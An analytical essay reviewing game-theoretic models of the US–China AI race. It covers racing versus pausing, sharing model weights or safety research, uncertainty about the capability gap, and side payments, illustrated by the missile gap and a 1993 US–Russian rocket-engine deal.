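In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically important work. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing improves a state's chance of winning. A state that pauses and wins is certain to keep control of its AI, but one that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, which is a catastrophe for both states. Winning safely is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe in the same units.

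The table applies their formulas to two hostile states, each of which gets nothing if the other wins. It shows how large C must be before each state pauses.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Leader pauses if the follower pauses | Follower pauses if the leader pauses | Leader pauses even if the follower races | Follower pauses even if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
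| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 88% | Any cost | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |
| 95% | Any cost | 3.9 | Any cost | 17.8 |

A leader that is far ahead can be careful and still probably win. The follower has little chance of winning unless it rushes, so it needs a stronger fear of catastrophe than the leader does before it pauses. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency, though an idealised race is only weak evidence of how governments would behave.

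These figures suggest that sharing a little could be more dangerous than sharing nothing. Suppose C is 2 and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning. The leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. If a transfer reduced the leader's chance only to 73 percent, both would race, and the risk of catastrophe would rise from about 6 percent to 15 percent. If the transfer closed the gap completely, each state would pause as long as it expected the other to, so a safe outcome would become possible.

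When the cost of catastrophe, C, is lower, even complete sharing raises the risk. If C is 1 and the leader has a 95 percent chance of winning, the leader pauses, the follower races and the risk is about 3 percent. At parity, both race and the risk is 15 percent. Closing the gap therefore helps only if both governments already consider a catastrophe bad enough that they would not both race at parity.

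A mutual pause is also easier to sustain if losing is bearable. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of a safe win, equal states would need a C of only about 0.8, half the figure for enemies who get nothing if they lose.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that racing can be against a state's interest, but it argues mostly in words. It starts with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revises it in three steps. Each number is one state's payoff.

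| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

For the second row, they point out that faster development leaves researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next arrives. For the third, they doubt that a small lead would let any state dominate the rest, since a rival only slightly behind could still defend itself, steal the leading model or sabotage it.

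The last row is a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so the table can't show how much danger it would take to produce one. The table also leaves out concern about relative gains. If the numbers were exact, giving relative gains any weight above 0.4 would turn the last row back into a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone would then be worth more than mutual restraint.

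### When the leader lets its rival catch up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop their AI at every moment, rather than just once, while safety research advances at a steady but slower rate. Once the more capable firm's AI exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

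They compare racing at full speed with "pacing", or developing AI no faster than safety research advances. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed makes its profits grow at a rate of 2, its rival's progress makes them shrink at a rate of 1, and safety research advances half as fast as AI can. Each firm's profits then grow at a rate of 1 if both race, and at 0.5, with no danger, if both pace. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to growth. When the rate of disaster is below 0.5, only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its own behaviour.

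A firm that paces alone gives up more, because its contribution to growth falls from 2 to 1 while its rival carries on as before. It will do so only if the disaster rate is above 1, so above that rate it is no longer stable for both firms to race. Between 0.5 and 1, it is stable for both to race and also for both to pace. Both firms are better off if both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone, since the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

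A more dangerous technology therefore makes restraint easier in this model, the opposite of Tan's result. Restraint is also easier when the rivals are patient and can see each other's progress promptly, since hidden AI models make pacing harder to sustain.

Pacing also requires the leading firm to give up its whole lead. The leader slows down while the follower keeps developing at full speed, and the two pace together only after the follower has caught up. In return, the leader gets a rival that will restrain itself. This is the closest any of these models comes to sharing, although the leader hands nothing over. The leader refuses even this trade if safety research is too far behind, because AI that is already ahead of safety stays dangerous during a pause, and the leader would have to wait too long.

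In this model, sharing AI weights with the follower would not help the leader. The danger depends only on the most capable AI in existence, so helping the follower catch up sooner would reduce the leader's profits sooner without reducing the danger. Sharing safety research could do more. Suppose the disaster rate is constant at 0.6, where racing and pacing are both stable. If joint work raised the speed of safety research from half to three quarters of the speed of AI, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. The disaster rate would then be above both cutoffs, and only pacing would be stable.

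### Why the models disagree

The models differ most in what happens when a state waits. In Tan's model, the rival deploys at once with the same chance of catastrophe, so waiting doesn't lower the risk. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike survives, and the more destructive a war would be, the less willing the state is to strike first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win and then use its AI safely, so pausing lowers the risk even when the rival races. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down can lead its rival to slow down later.

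Tan compares his model with an earlier one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND research institute, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes their different results to timing. The states in the RAND model choose before the race begins, when each can still respond to the other's restraint, while those in his model are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate.

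The size of the prize also matters. In Tan's model the loser gets almost nothing, while in Fudenberg and Koh's neither firm ever wins outright and both keep earning profits as long as they avoid disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption looks closer to AI development so far, in which companies have released new systems every few months and none has put its rivals out of business. Tan's would become more accurate if one further advance did decide the contest, especially if both governments could see it coming.

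Two states that shared everything and stopped competing might still move faster than would be safe for the rest of the world. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons that AI companies go too fast. They want to win, and each bears only part of the risk its speed creates. In his illustrative model, three racing companies pass through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. If racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, competition accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25 percent, competition accounts for 44 percent.

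### Less reason to rush, but more hands on the model

Applying any of these models to sharing means adding a move in which the leader gives its AI away, then working out how this changes the risk. Sharing raises the risk in one way and lowers it in another.

A follower that receives a good model has less reason to cut corners on safety to catch up, and less reason to attack before it falls further behind. The leader may also slow down, since it no longer has a lead to protect. But the follower can then cause a catastrophe by itself, through an accident or by using the model as a weapon. Of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, sharing makes preventive war less likely but could make deliberate misuse more likely. Making the model perfectly obedient would not prevent misuse, because it would do whatever the follower asked.

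Suppose racing carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. If sharing ends the race and each state then has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster independently of the other, the total risk is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent. If the follower is less careful and has a 15 percent chance, the total is about 19 percent. Sharing reduces the risk in both cases, but if the model leaks to three more states as careless as the follower, the total rises to about 50 percent, which is higher than the risk from racing.

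Sharing a model adds danger only until the follower would have built a similar one anyway. Chinese models are only months behind on hacking tests, so a gift of weights might bring some dangers forward by about half a year. The calming effect could be just as brief, because both states will want the next model once the follower has caught up. Roussel and colleagues expect the temptation to sprint to be strongest when rivals are close. A single gift might therefore delay a race for a few months and then make it more intense, unless the leader also promised later models or the two states built them together.

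*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests joint control of a single system. If companies or governments could all contribute their aims to one AI and oversee it together, none would need to build its own to have a say. This removes some of the reason to race without giving each state a separate copy. But each would have to trust that the others were not secretly building a better one.

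Safety techniques are the easiest thing to share, because they can reduce the danger without giving the follower a dangerous model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Cold War precedent of American officials telling the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These devices make an accidental war less likely without making missiles more powerful. The paper argues that sharing such information would signal a wish to cooperate, and that other states would probably adopt any method that made AI reliably obey its developers.

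Tan's saviour premium gives the leader another reason to share safety techniques. A leader that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has a reason to hurry, so that the rival doesn't deploy first. Helping the rival become equally safe removes that reason. But some safety methods also make models more useful, so a leader worried about its rank would still have to choose carefully which ones to share.

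### Why perceived risk is what counts

A government acts on what it believes about the danger, and that belief may be wrong. In the opening example, if racing actually carried a 50 percent risk of catastrophe and sharing would cut it to 5 percent, the leader would do better to share. But it would refuse if it believed the risk from racing was only 10 percent. A leader could also give away its lead because it feared a danger that did not exist.

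The two governments may also disagree about how dangerous AI is. A leader that is very afraid of AI might share its model to calm the race, and a less worried follower might then use the model to pull ahead. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and leave differing beliefs to later work. Each side may also suspect the other of exaggerating the danger, the leader to keep everyone else behind and the follower to slow the leader down.

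Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and government action to show that fear of AI is growing. In polls from 2023, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and 61 percent of Americans thought it posed risks to humanity. That October, President Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety, and the next month 28 countries signed a declaration in Britain that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. But this evidence doesn't show how high leaders thought the risk was, or whether they would have given up any advantage to reduce it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

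Leaders of AI companies have since become more outspoken. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to pace the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rival companies soon supported him. When Trump refused to "integrate" with China later that month, he spoke about the American lead, not the danger.

Governments can also make a race more likely by persuading rivals that one has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, but that a state which announced one might convince its rival that it had to join. The two states would then start the race they said they feared by preparing to win it.

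### When a rival's victory seems as bad as a catastrophe

Some people in Washington talk as if losing to China would be as bad as a global disaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on AI was reportedly influential there, wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". A government that believes this will give little weight to the argument that racing is dangerous.

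Suppose a state values both a rival's victory and a catastrophe at 0. If it holds back while the rival races, it gets 0 whether the rival wins or causes a catastrophe. If it races too, it has at least some chance of winning safely. So if it expects the rival to race, it will race at any risk short of certain catastrophe.

Sharing also becomes less attractive if the follower might use the model to overtake the leader. In the opening example, suppose sharing cuts the risk of catastrophe to 5 percent but gives the follower a one in four chance of overtaking and winning. If the leader values a follower win at 4, a little below parity, it shares when racing carries a risk of catastrophe above 48 percent. If the leader values a follower win at 0, the threshold rises to 57 percent.

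Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, and this seems right, since the people of a defeated country are still alive and may recover their independence. If both states accepted this, and thought extinction likely enough when both raced, each would rather hold back while the other raced than race too. The bottom row of the decision table would then no longer be a stag hunt, because holding back would be the better choice whatever the other state did.

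If a government considers defeat as bad as extinction, more evidence that AI is dangerous is unlikely to persuade it to share frontier AI. It might be more willing to share if it came to believe defeat would be bearable, for example because its nuclear weapons would still deter an attack or because a rival a few months ahead could not use that lead to dominate it.

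## Uncertainty about the size of the capability gap

Neither Washington nor Beijing can be sure how large the American lead is, whereas the leader in the discussion so far has always known how far ahead it is. Estimates published in April and May 2026 ranged from almost nothing to about eight months.

A leader that misjudges the gap by a few months can make the wrong choice about whether to share. Suppose each month of lead is worth 1 to the leader, and sharing would close the gap but bring benefits worth 6. If the gap is 4 months, the leader gives up 4 to gain 6 and should share. If the gap is 12 months, it gives up 12 and should refuse. If it thinks the two are equally likely, its expected loss is 8, so it refuses. If the gap is actually 4 months, it has turned down a deal that would have left it better off by 2.

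This leader shares only if it puts the chance of a 12-month gap below 25 percent. Learning the true gap before deciding would be worth 1 to it on average, because it could then share whenever the gap was small. But uncertainty doesn't always make a leader more cautious. If sharing were worth 9, the leader would share at even odds, and half the time it would give away a lead worth 12.

### What the published estimates measure

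Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score for each model. For each day since 2023, it calculated how long before that day the best American model had scored no higher than the best Chinese model then available. Up to December 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. With this method, the gap grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, even if Chinese researchers are making good progress, and then drops suddenly.

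For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a gap of 4 months between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, regardless of country. This gap has usually been similar to the one between American and Chinese models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. But the open–closed gap would widen if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, and it would disappear if an American company published a frontier model, even if Chinese developers had neither fallen further behind nor caught up.

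The length of the gap also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's estimate of 4 months treats an open model as level with an older closed one unless a statistical test shows that the closed one was clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is 6 months. Open models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about 7 months of progress.

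CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about 8 months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek reported results level with those of American models that were only about 2 months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two whose questions are not public. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test, so a faulty setup probably doesn't explain the difference. But both evaluators have a stake in the result. DeepSeek was testing its own product, and NIST, the agency CAISI belongs to, describes CAISI as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

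The gap of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in mid-2026 applies only to hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Even within hacking, the gap varies by task. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched American models 4 months older on short exercises, but only one almost 7 months older on long simulated attacks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released that July, did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still places it significantly below the newest frontier models.

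All these comparisons predate GPT-6 Astra, which later broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, so the gap may have widened since.

### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI's results show how much the gap varies with the test. Both models in the table came out in April 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
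| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The two models are closest on the mathematics contests, where both get nearly everything right. These tests are saturated, meaning that a better model has little room to score higher, so a near tie is weak evidence of which model is stronger. The gaps are wide on the harder tests, though this could be partly because DeepSeek's model is better at mathematics than at hacking. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, but a defence ministry might care mostly about the hacking score, and a health ministry hoping for new medicines might think the two countries almost level.

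Benchmarks probably also explain the most striking claim of near-parity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and Business Today (2026) quotes its finding that Anthropic's best model led by just 2.7 percent in March. But Stanford HAI also warns that AI is progressing faster than the tests built to measure it. The 2.7 percent lead is also a difference in score, which cannot be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores on that measure rise. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

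Public tests also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, whether for safety or to stay ahead of competitors. Suppose American developers use their best models internally for 4 months before releasing them, and Chinese developers for only 1 month. A public gap of 7 months would then hide a real gap of 10. American officials who knew about their own country's secret models but not China's would put it at 11. (In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy also makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.)

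Copying also makes the follower look closer than it is. A company that trains its model on a leading model's answers can reach similar scores on familiar tasks without knowing how to build such a model from scratch. The Decoder suggested that this distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at hacking. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public ones.

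A follower that relies on copying is further behind in know-how than in the capability of its models. The gap between the models determines how much the follower would gain from a copy of the weights. The gap in know-how matters more if the leader is considering sharing its training methods, because those would help the follower most with the work it has so far avoided by copying.

### Leading "by a lot"

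Trump said several times in January 2026, and again that September, that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, rated this half true because the experts it cited agreed that there was a lead but put it at months. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had said in June 2025 that the lead was three to six months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said six months. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimated that a Chinese company takes six to 18 months to match the best new American model.

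Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said China was "nanoseconds" behind. He has a commercial reason to say so, because restricting Nvidia's sales to China seems pointless if China has nearly caught up.

None of these figures really refutes Trump, because "a lot" doesn't specify a number of months. A model with 12 times the odds of solving a task is a lot better, at least for a hacking unit that can use it immediately. But the phrase is too vague to settle whether the leader should share. In the opening example the leader should share if the gap is below 6 months, so an official who accepted Sacks's range would generally favour the deal and one who accepted CAISI's 8 months would oppose it, even if they agreed about everything else.

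### What an offer or a request gives away

Each government knows more about its own best models than about its rival's, so a proposal to share tells the other side something.

Suppose the leader would share its model with a follower 4 months behind, but not with one 12 months behind. The follower values each month of catching up at 1 but loses 5 by asking for the model, because asking is embarrassing and means admitting dependence. It would therefore ask if it were 12 months behind but not if it were 4 months behind. A leader that understood this would take any request as a sign that the gap was 12 months, and would refuse. Buyers of used cars have a similar problem, since the owners keenest to sell tend to have the worst cars.

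Offering to share can also remove the leader's reason to do so, because the offer can reveal that the gap is small. Suppose that sharing is worth 6 to the leader, and that 4 of this is a payment from the follower, equal to half of what the follower expects to gain. At even odds the follower expects to gain 8 months, so it pays 4. But if it knows that the leader would offer only when the gap was small, it can infer from the offer that the gap is 4 months. It then pays only 2, and sharing is worth 4 to the leader, the same as keeping its lead. The follower might also suspect that the leader is holding back something much better, and this suspicion could cause problems in a joint laboratory too.

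Statements about the gap are even less reliable than offers, because both governments have reasons to overstate their capabilities and to understate them. A leader might exaggerate its lead to attract customers or persuade the follower to give up, or play it down to get more money from its legislature. A follower that wants the leader's model has a reason to make the gap look small, so that the leader seems to have little to lose by sharing. But looking close may provoke tighter export controls, so the follower also has a reason to stay quiet about its best work.

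Published weights are better evidence than a developer's own claims, because outsiders can test the model on questions it has never seen. DeepSeek can't inflate V4 Pro's results on such a test. Testing the weights therefore gives American officials a lower bound on what Chinese developers can do, though a developer may be holding back a better model.

### When better information makes a race more dangerous

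*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that whether it is safer for both governments to know the true gap depends on how much a small lead matters.

In their model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is

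P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m is how decisive the race is. If one state's performance is 0.2 higher, it wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 88 percent of the time when m is 10. The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the states.

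Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In the second, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. Their example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was hidden in closed cities that most maps left out. In the third, both capabilities are public, as when the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs in 1952 and 1953.

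Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the follower can't expect to win by cutting safety and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. States that discover they are close cut safety drastically, since a small improvement could decide the race. Unless the race is very decisive, the first effect is stronger and openness lowers the risk. In a highly decisive race between hostile states, openness can raise it. In the main illustration, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, openness switches from lowering the risk to raising it when m is 6, at which a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning.

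The reason is clearest in the extreme case where the state with the higher performance always wins. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. When η is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 90 percent with a gap of 0.09, 50 percent with a gap of 0.45, and zero with a gap of 0.9 or more.

Averaged over all the gaps that could occur when capabilities range from 0 to 3, the model's formulas put the chance of disaster at about 27 percent if capabilities are public, 13 percent if each state knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even its own. When each state knows only its own capability, a strong state expects to win and can be careful whether or not its rival is close. The danger then comes mainly when both states are weak, which, with such a wide range of capabilities, happens less often than the two being close together.

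Giving away an AI model's weights would narrow the gap and show the follower exactly what the leader had. This is the worst combination in a decisive race, because the two states would be close and both would know it. The race model doesn't include sharing weights, and each state chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't show whether the two would slow down afterwards. It does suggest that the danger is greater if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, as it could if both states kept testing dangerous AI.

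It is uncertain whether AI is a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the path to success becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of safety.

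Small leads in AI don't seem to have been decisive so far, so better estimates of the gap would probably make the race safer for now. That could change as the path to more powerful AI becomes clearer. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that states have more reason to pause when they are less sure a sprint could succeed.

The size of the gap may also determine whether sharing can prevent a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Two governments that disagree about the gap may therefore disagree about whether the pact could last.

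### The missile gap

American governments have badly misjudged a lead before. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that by then the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election. In 1961 American officials learned, partly from photographs taken by the first spy satellites, that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles and the United States had 40.

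Khrushchev hoped that Americans who thought they were far behind would give up the race and accept Soviet demands, but they built missiles faster. A follower that exaggerates its AI capabilities to make sharing look like a small concession could similarly frighten the leader into racing.

The mistake was only one cause of the build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. When it learned this, Kennedy had already promised a stronger force, and the Air Force and its suppliers wanted to keep building. Correcting an estimate of the AI gap might likewise do little to change a policy that companies and officials already depend on.

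Satellites could settle the missile question because launch sites are large and hard to hide, but they cannot show what an AI model can do. American officials can, however, download a Chinese open-weight model and test it themselves, which their predecessors in 1957 could not do with a Soviet missile. They are therefore better informed than those predecessors were, as long as Chinese companies keep releasing the weights of their best models.

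## Side payments and issue linkage to offset unequal gains

Even a leader that knew the capability gap exactly might refuse to share its AI because the follower would gain more. The follower could offer a side payment, something of value such as money or research results, to make the deal acceptable. Or it could propose issue linkage, which joins two negotiations so that a gain in one offsets a loss in the other.

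### How much the follower would have to pay

In the earlier example, a transfer of model weights was worth 4 to the leader and 10 to the follower. If the follower also pays an amount s, the gains become 4 + s and 10 − s, and the leader's utility is

U = (4 + s) − r(10 − s)

Each unit of payment adds 1 + r to the leader's utility, because it makes the leader richer and the follower poorer. At r = 0.5, the leader refuses the transfer without a payment but accepts if the payment s is at least about 0.7. A follower with the same weight will pay up to about 5.3, so any payment in between would suit both. At r = 1, only a payment of exactly 3 is acceptable to both. It leaves each with a gain of 7 but a utility of zero, so neither has a reason to make the deal.

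This assumes that the payment shifts power as much as the model does. If the follower pays in cheaper medicines or consumer goods, the leader's citizens live better but the leader is no stronger compared with its rival. The payment then raises only the leader's absolute gain:

U = (1 − r)(4 + s) + r(4 − 10)

At r = 0.5, the leader needs a payment of at least 2, three times as much as before. At r = 1, the first term disappears, and the leader's utility is −6 whatever the follower pays.

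| Weight on relative gains, r | Payments both accept if payment shifts power | Payments both accept if payment adds only welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 to 5.3 | 2 to 16 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 20 to 34 |
| 1 | 3 only | None |

Some payments in the right-hand column exceed the follower's whole gain of 10, because a follower that cares about rank will give up some comfort to gain power. The Soviet Union did this in the early 1930s, when it exported grain during a famine to pay for foreign machinery. A follower that cares only about its absolute gain would never pay more than 10, and a payment of 10 is enough only if the leader's r is 0.7 or less.

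Most real payments fall between the two columns. Money can buy warships, though a rich leading state may be short of shipyards rather than money. Minerals used in missile parts shift power more directly.

### Joining two negotiations

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, wrote that most well-known proposals to link issues have been attempts to use power in one area to extract concessions in another. They gave a second reason for linkage, based on the economics of exchange, which is that two countries can both benefit if each gives way on the issue where the other has more to gain.

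Suppose the follower could also lift its limits on mineral exports, and that doing so would be worth 8 to the leader and 2 to the follower. At r = 0.5, the leader values the AI transfer alone at −1 and the follower values the minerals deal alone at −2, so neither deal happens by itself. Together, the two deals give each state 12, which each values at 6. Because no money changes hands, neither government has to name a price for a frontier model.

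Linkage can also ruin a deal that would have succeeded alone. Sebenius (1983) found in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding issues can create or enlarge the range of terms both sides would accept, but can also shrink or eliminate it. For example, a channel for reporting AI incidents might give each state a gain of 1, which each values at 0.5 when r is 0.5. If the follower refuses to sign unless the leader also shares its model, the package gives the leader 5 and the follower 11. The leader values this package at −0.5 and refuses, so both lose the channel.

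Bigger packages are also harder to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that both of these early works stressed the added transaction costs. A deal that trades AI for minerals would need approval from defence, trade and mining officials in both states, any of whom might object.

### Why the leader may not trust the payment

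Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation as a problem of bargaining over terms, followed by a problem of enforcing them. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep their word, but also more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will have to live with those terms for longer.

Enforcement is particularly hard when one side delivers everything at the start. If the follower promises a payment of 3 in six instalments of 0.5 and stops after one, the leader has gained 4.5 and the follower 9.5. At r = 0.5 the leader values that at −0.25, so it would have done better to refuse, and it can't take the model back. If the follower pays in full beforehand, the leader may keep the money and hand over an inferior model. Exchanging one model for one payment at a time would reduce both risks as long as the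 follower still needed the next model.

The transfer also strengthens the follower's position in later bargaining. In the earlier example of the disputed prize, the follower held 30 out of 100, and after receiving the model it could credibly demand 35, because war would cost it only 5. If it had paid for the model by giving up 3 of the territory, it would hold 27 but could still demand 35. The leader would then have to concede 8 instead of 5, losing the whole payment. Money the leader has already spent is safer, because the follower can't seize it.

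Fearon modeled this problem as bargaining over territory in which neither state can promise not to demand more once it has grown stronger. He found that war can still be avoided. If small transfers change the odds of winning only slightly, the state under pressure makes a series of small concessions, each just large enough that the other state prefers it to fighting. The concessions end in a stable division if land adds little to military strength, but they can continue until one state has almost disappeared if it adds a lot.

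War becomes possible in the model if a single transfer sharply shifts the odds of victory, as when a state gains land on the far side of a mountain range. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism underlies preventive war and disputes over things that affect future power, such as the 1938 dispute over Czechoslovakia. The Munich agreement gave Germany the Czech border fortifications, and Germany took Prague within six months.

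A leader can't hand over a tenth of a newly released frontier model, but it could make the steps smaller by sharing older models first. It could also ask the follower to give up some military capability in return, such as missiles, instead of promising money. If the follower scrapped missiles worth 6 to it, each side would gain 4 from the exchange. The follower could later rebuild the missiles, but that would take years, whereas it could stop a payment overnight.

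### Russia's rocket engines and the space station

In 1993 the United States used a side payment to stop a transfer of technology. The Russian company Glavkosmos had a contract, worth an estimated $350 million, to supply India's space agency with cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold liquid fuel, and the knowledge to build more. India said it wanted the engines to launch satellites, but the United States feared that the know-how would help India build missiles. In May 1992 the Bush administration banned American trade and government contracts with both organisations for two years, according to a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

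President Boris Yeltsin offered Bill Clinton a compromise when they met in Vancouver in April 1993. He said Russia could not completely back out of a Soviet contract but might deliver the engines without the technology. In return, he wanted an agreement on space launches (White House, *Meeting with Russian President Boris Yeltsin on Security Issues*, 1993).

The two governments agreed in July to a deal along these lines, under which Russia would freeze the sale, renegotiate it and follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a pact restricting missile exports. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) reported that the Clinton administration had threatened more sanctions but offered the prospect of "billions" in contracts, including launches of American commercial satellites. One official said the engines might sell for only $2 million or $3 million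 each without the technology, so Russia was giving up most of the contract's value.

India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reports that Russia's space chief, Yuri Koptev, told a parliamentary hearing that staying on good terms with Washington would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India. On 2 September, Vice President Al Gore announced that Russia would join the space station and obey the missile rules, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The Office of Technology Assessment put NASA's purchases from Russia in fiscal years 1994 to 1997 at nearly $650 million.

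Russia largely kept to the revised terms. India received seven finished engines, which it used on the first version of its heavy rocket, according to Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation*. But the agreement could not undo the teaching Russian engineers had already done. A Glavkosmos spokesman claimed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* (1993) that about 80 percent of the technology had already gone to India, though an American diplomat said India couldn't complete the engines without the rest. Indian scientists also said they had the drawings, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. If they did, the drawings were not enough to keep India on schedule, since it expected to make its own engine within four years but did not fly one successfully until 2014.

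The American gain in security is harder to judge. Cryogenic fuel boils away, so it is impractical for a missile that must stand ready, and The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that no country has fielded a missile with such an engine. Still, the skills needed to make rocket engines could have helped India's missile programme indirectly. Koptev also told the parliament that cancelling the contract would remove a possible competitor to Russia and the United States in satellite launches, and Washington may have wanted that too.

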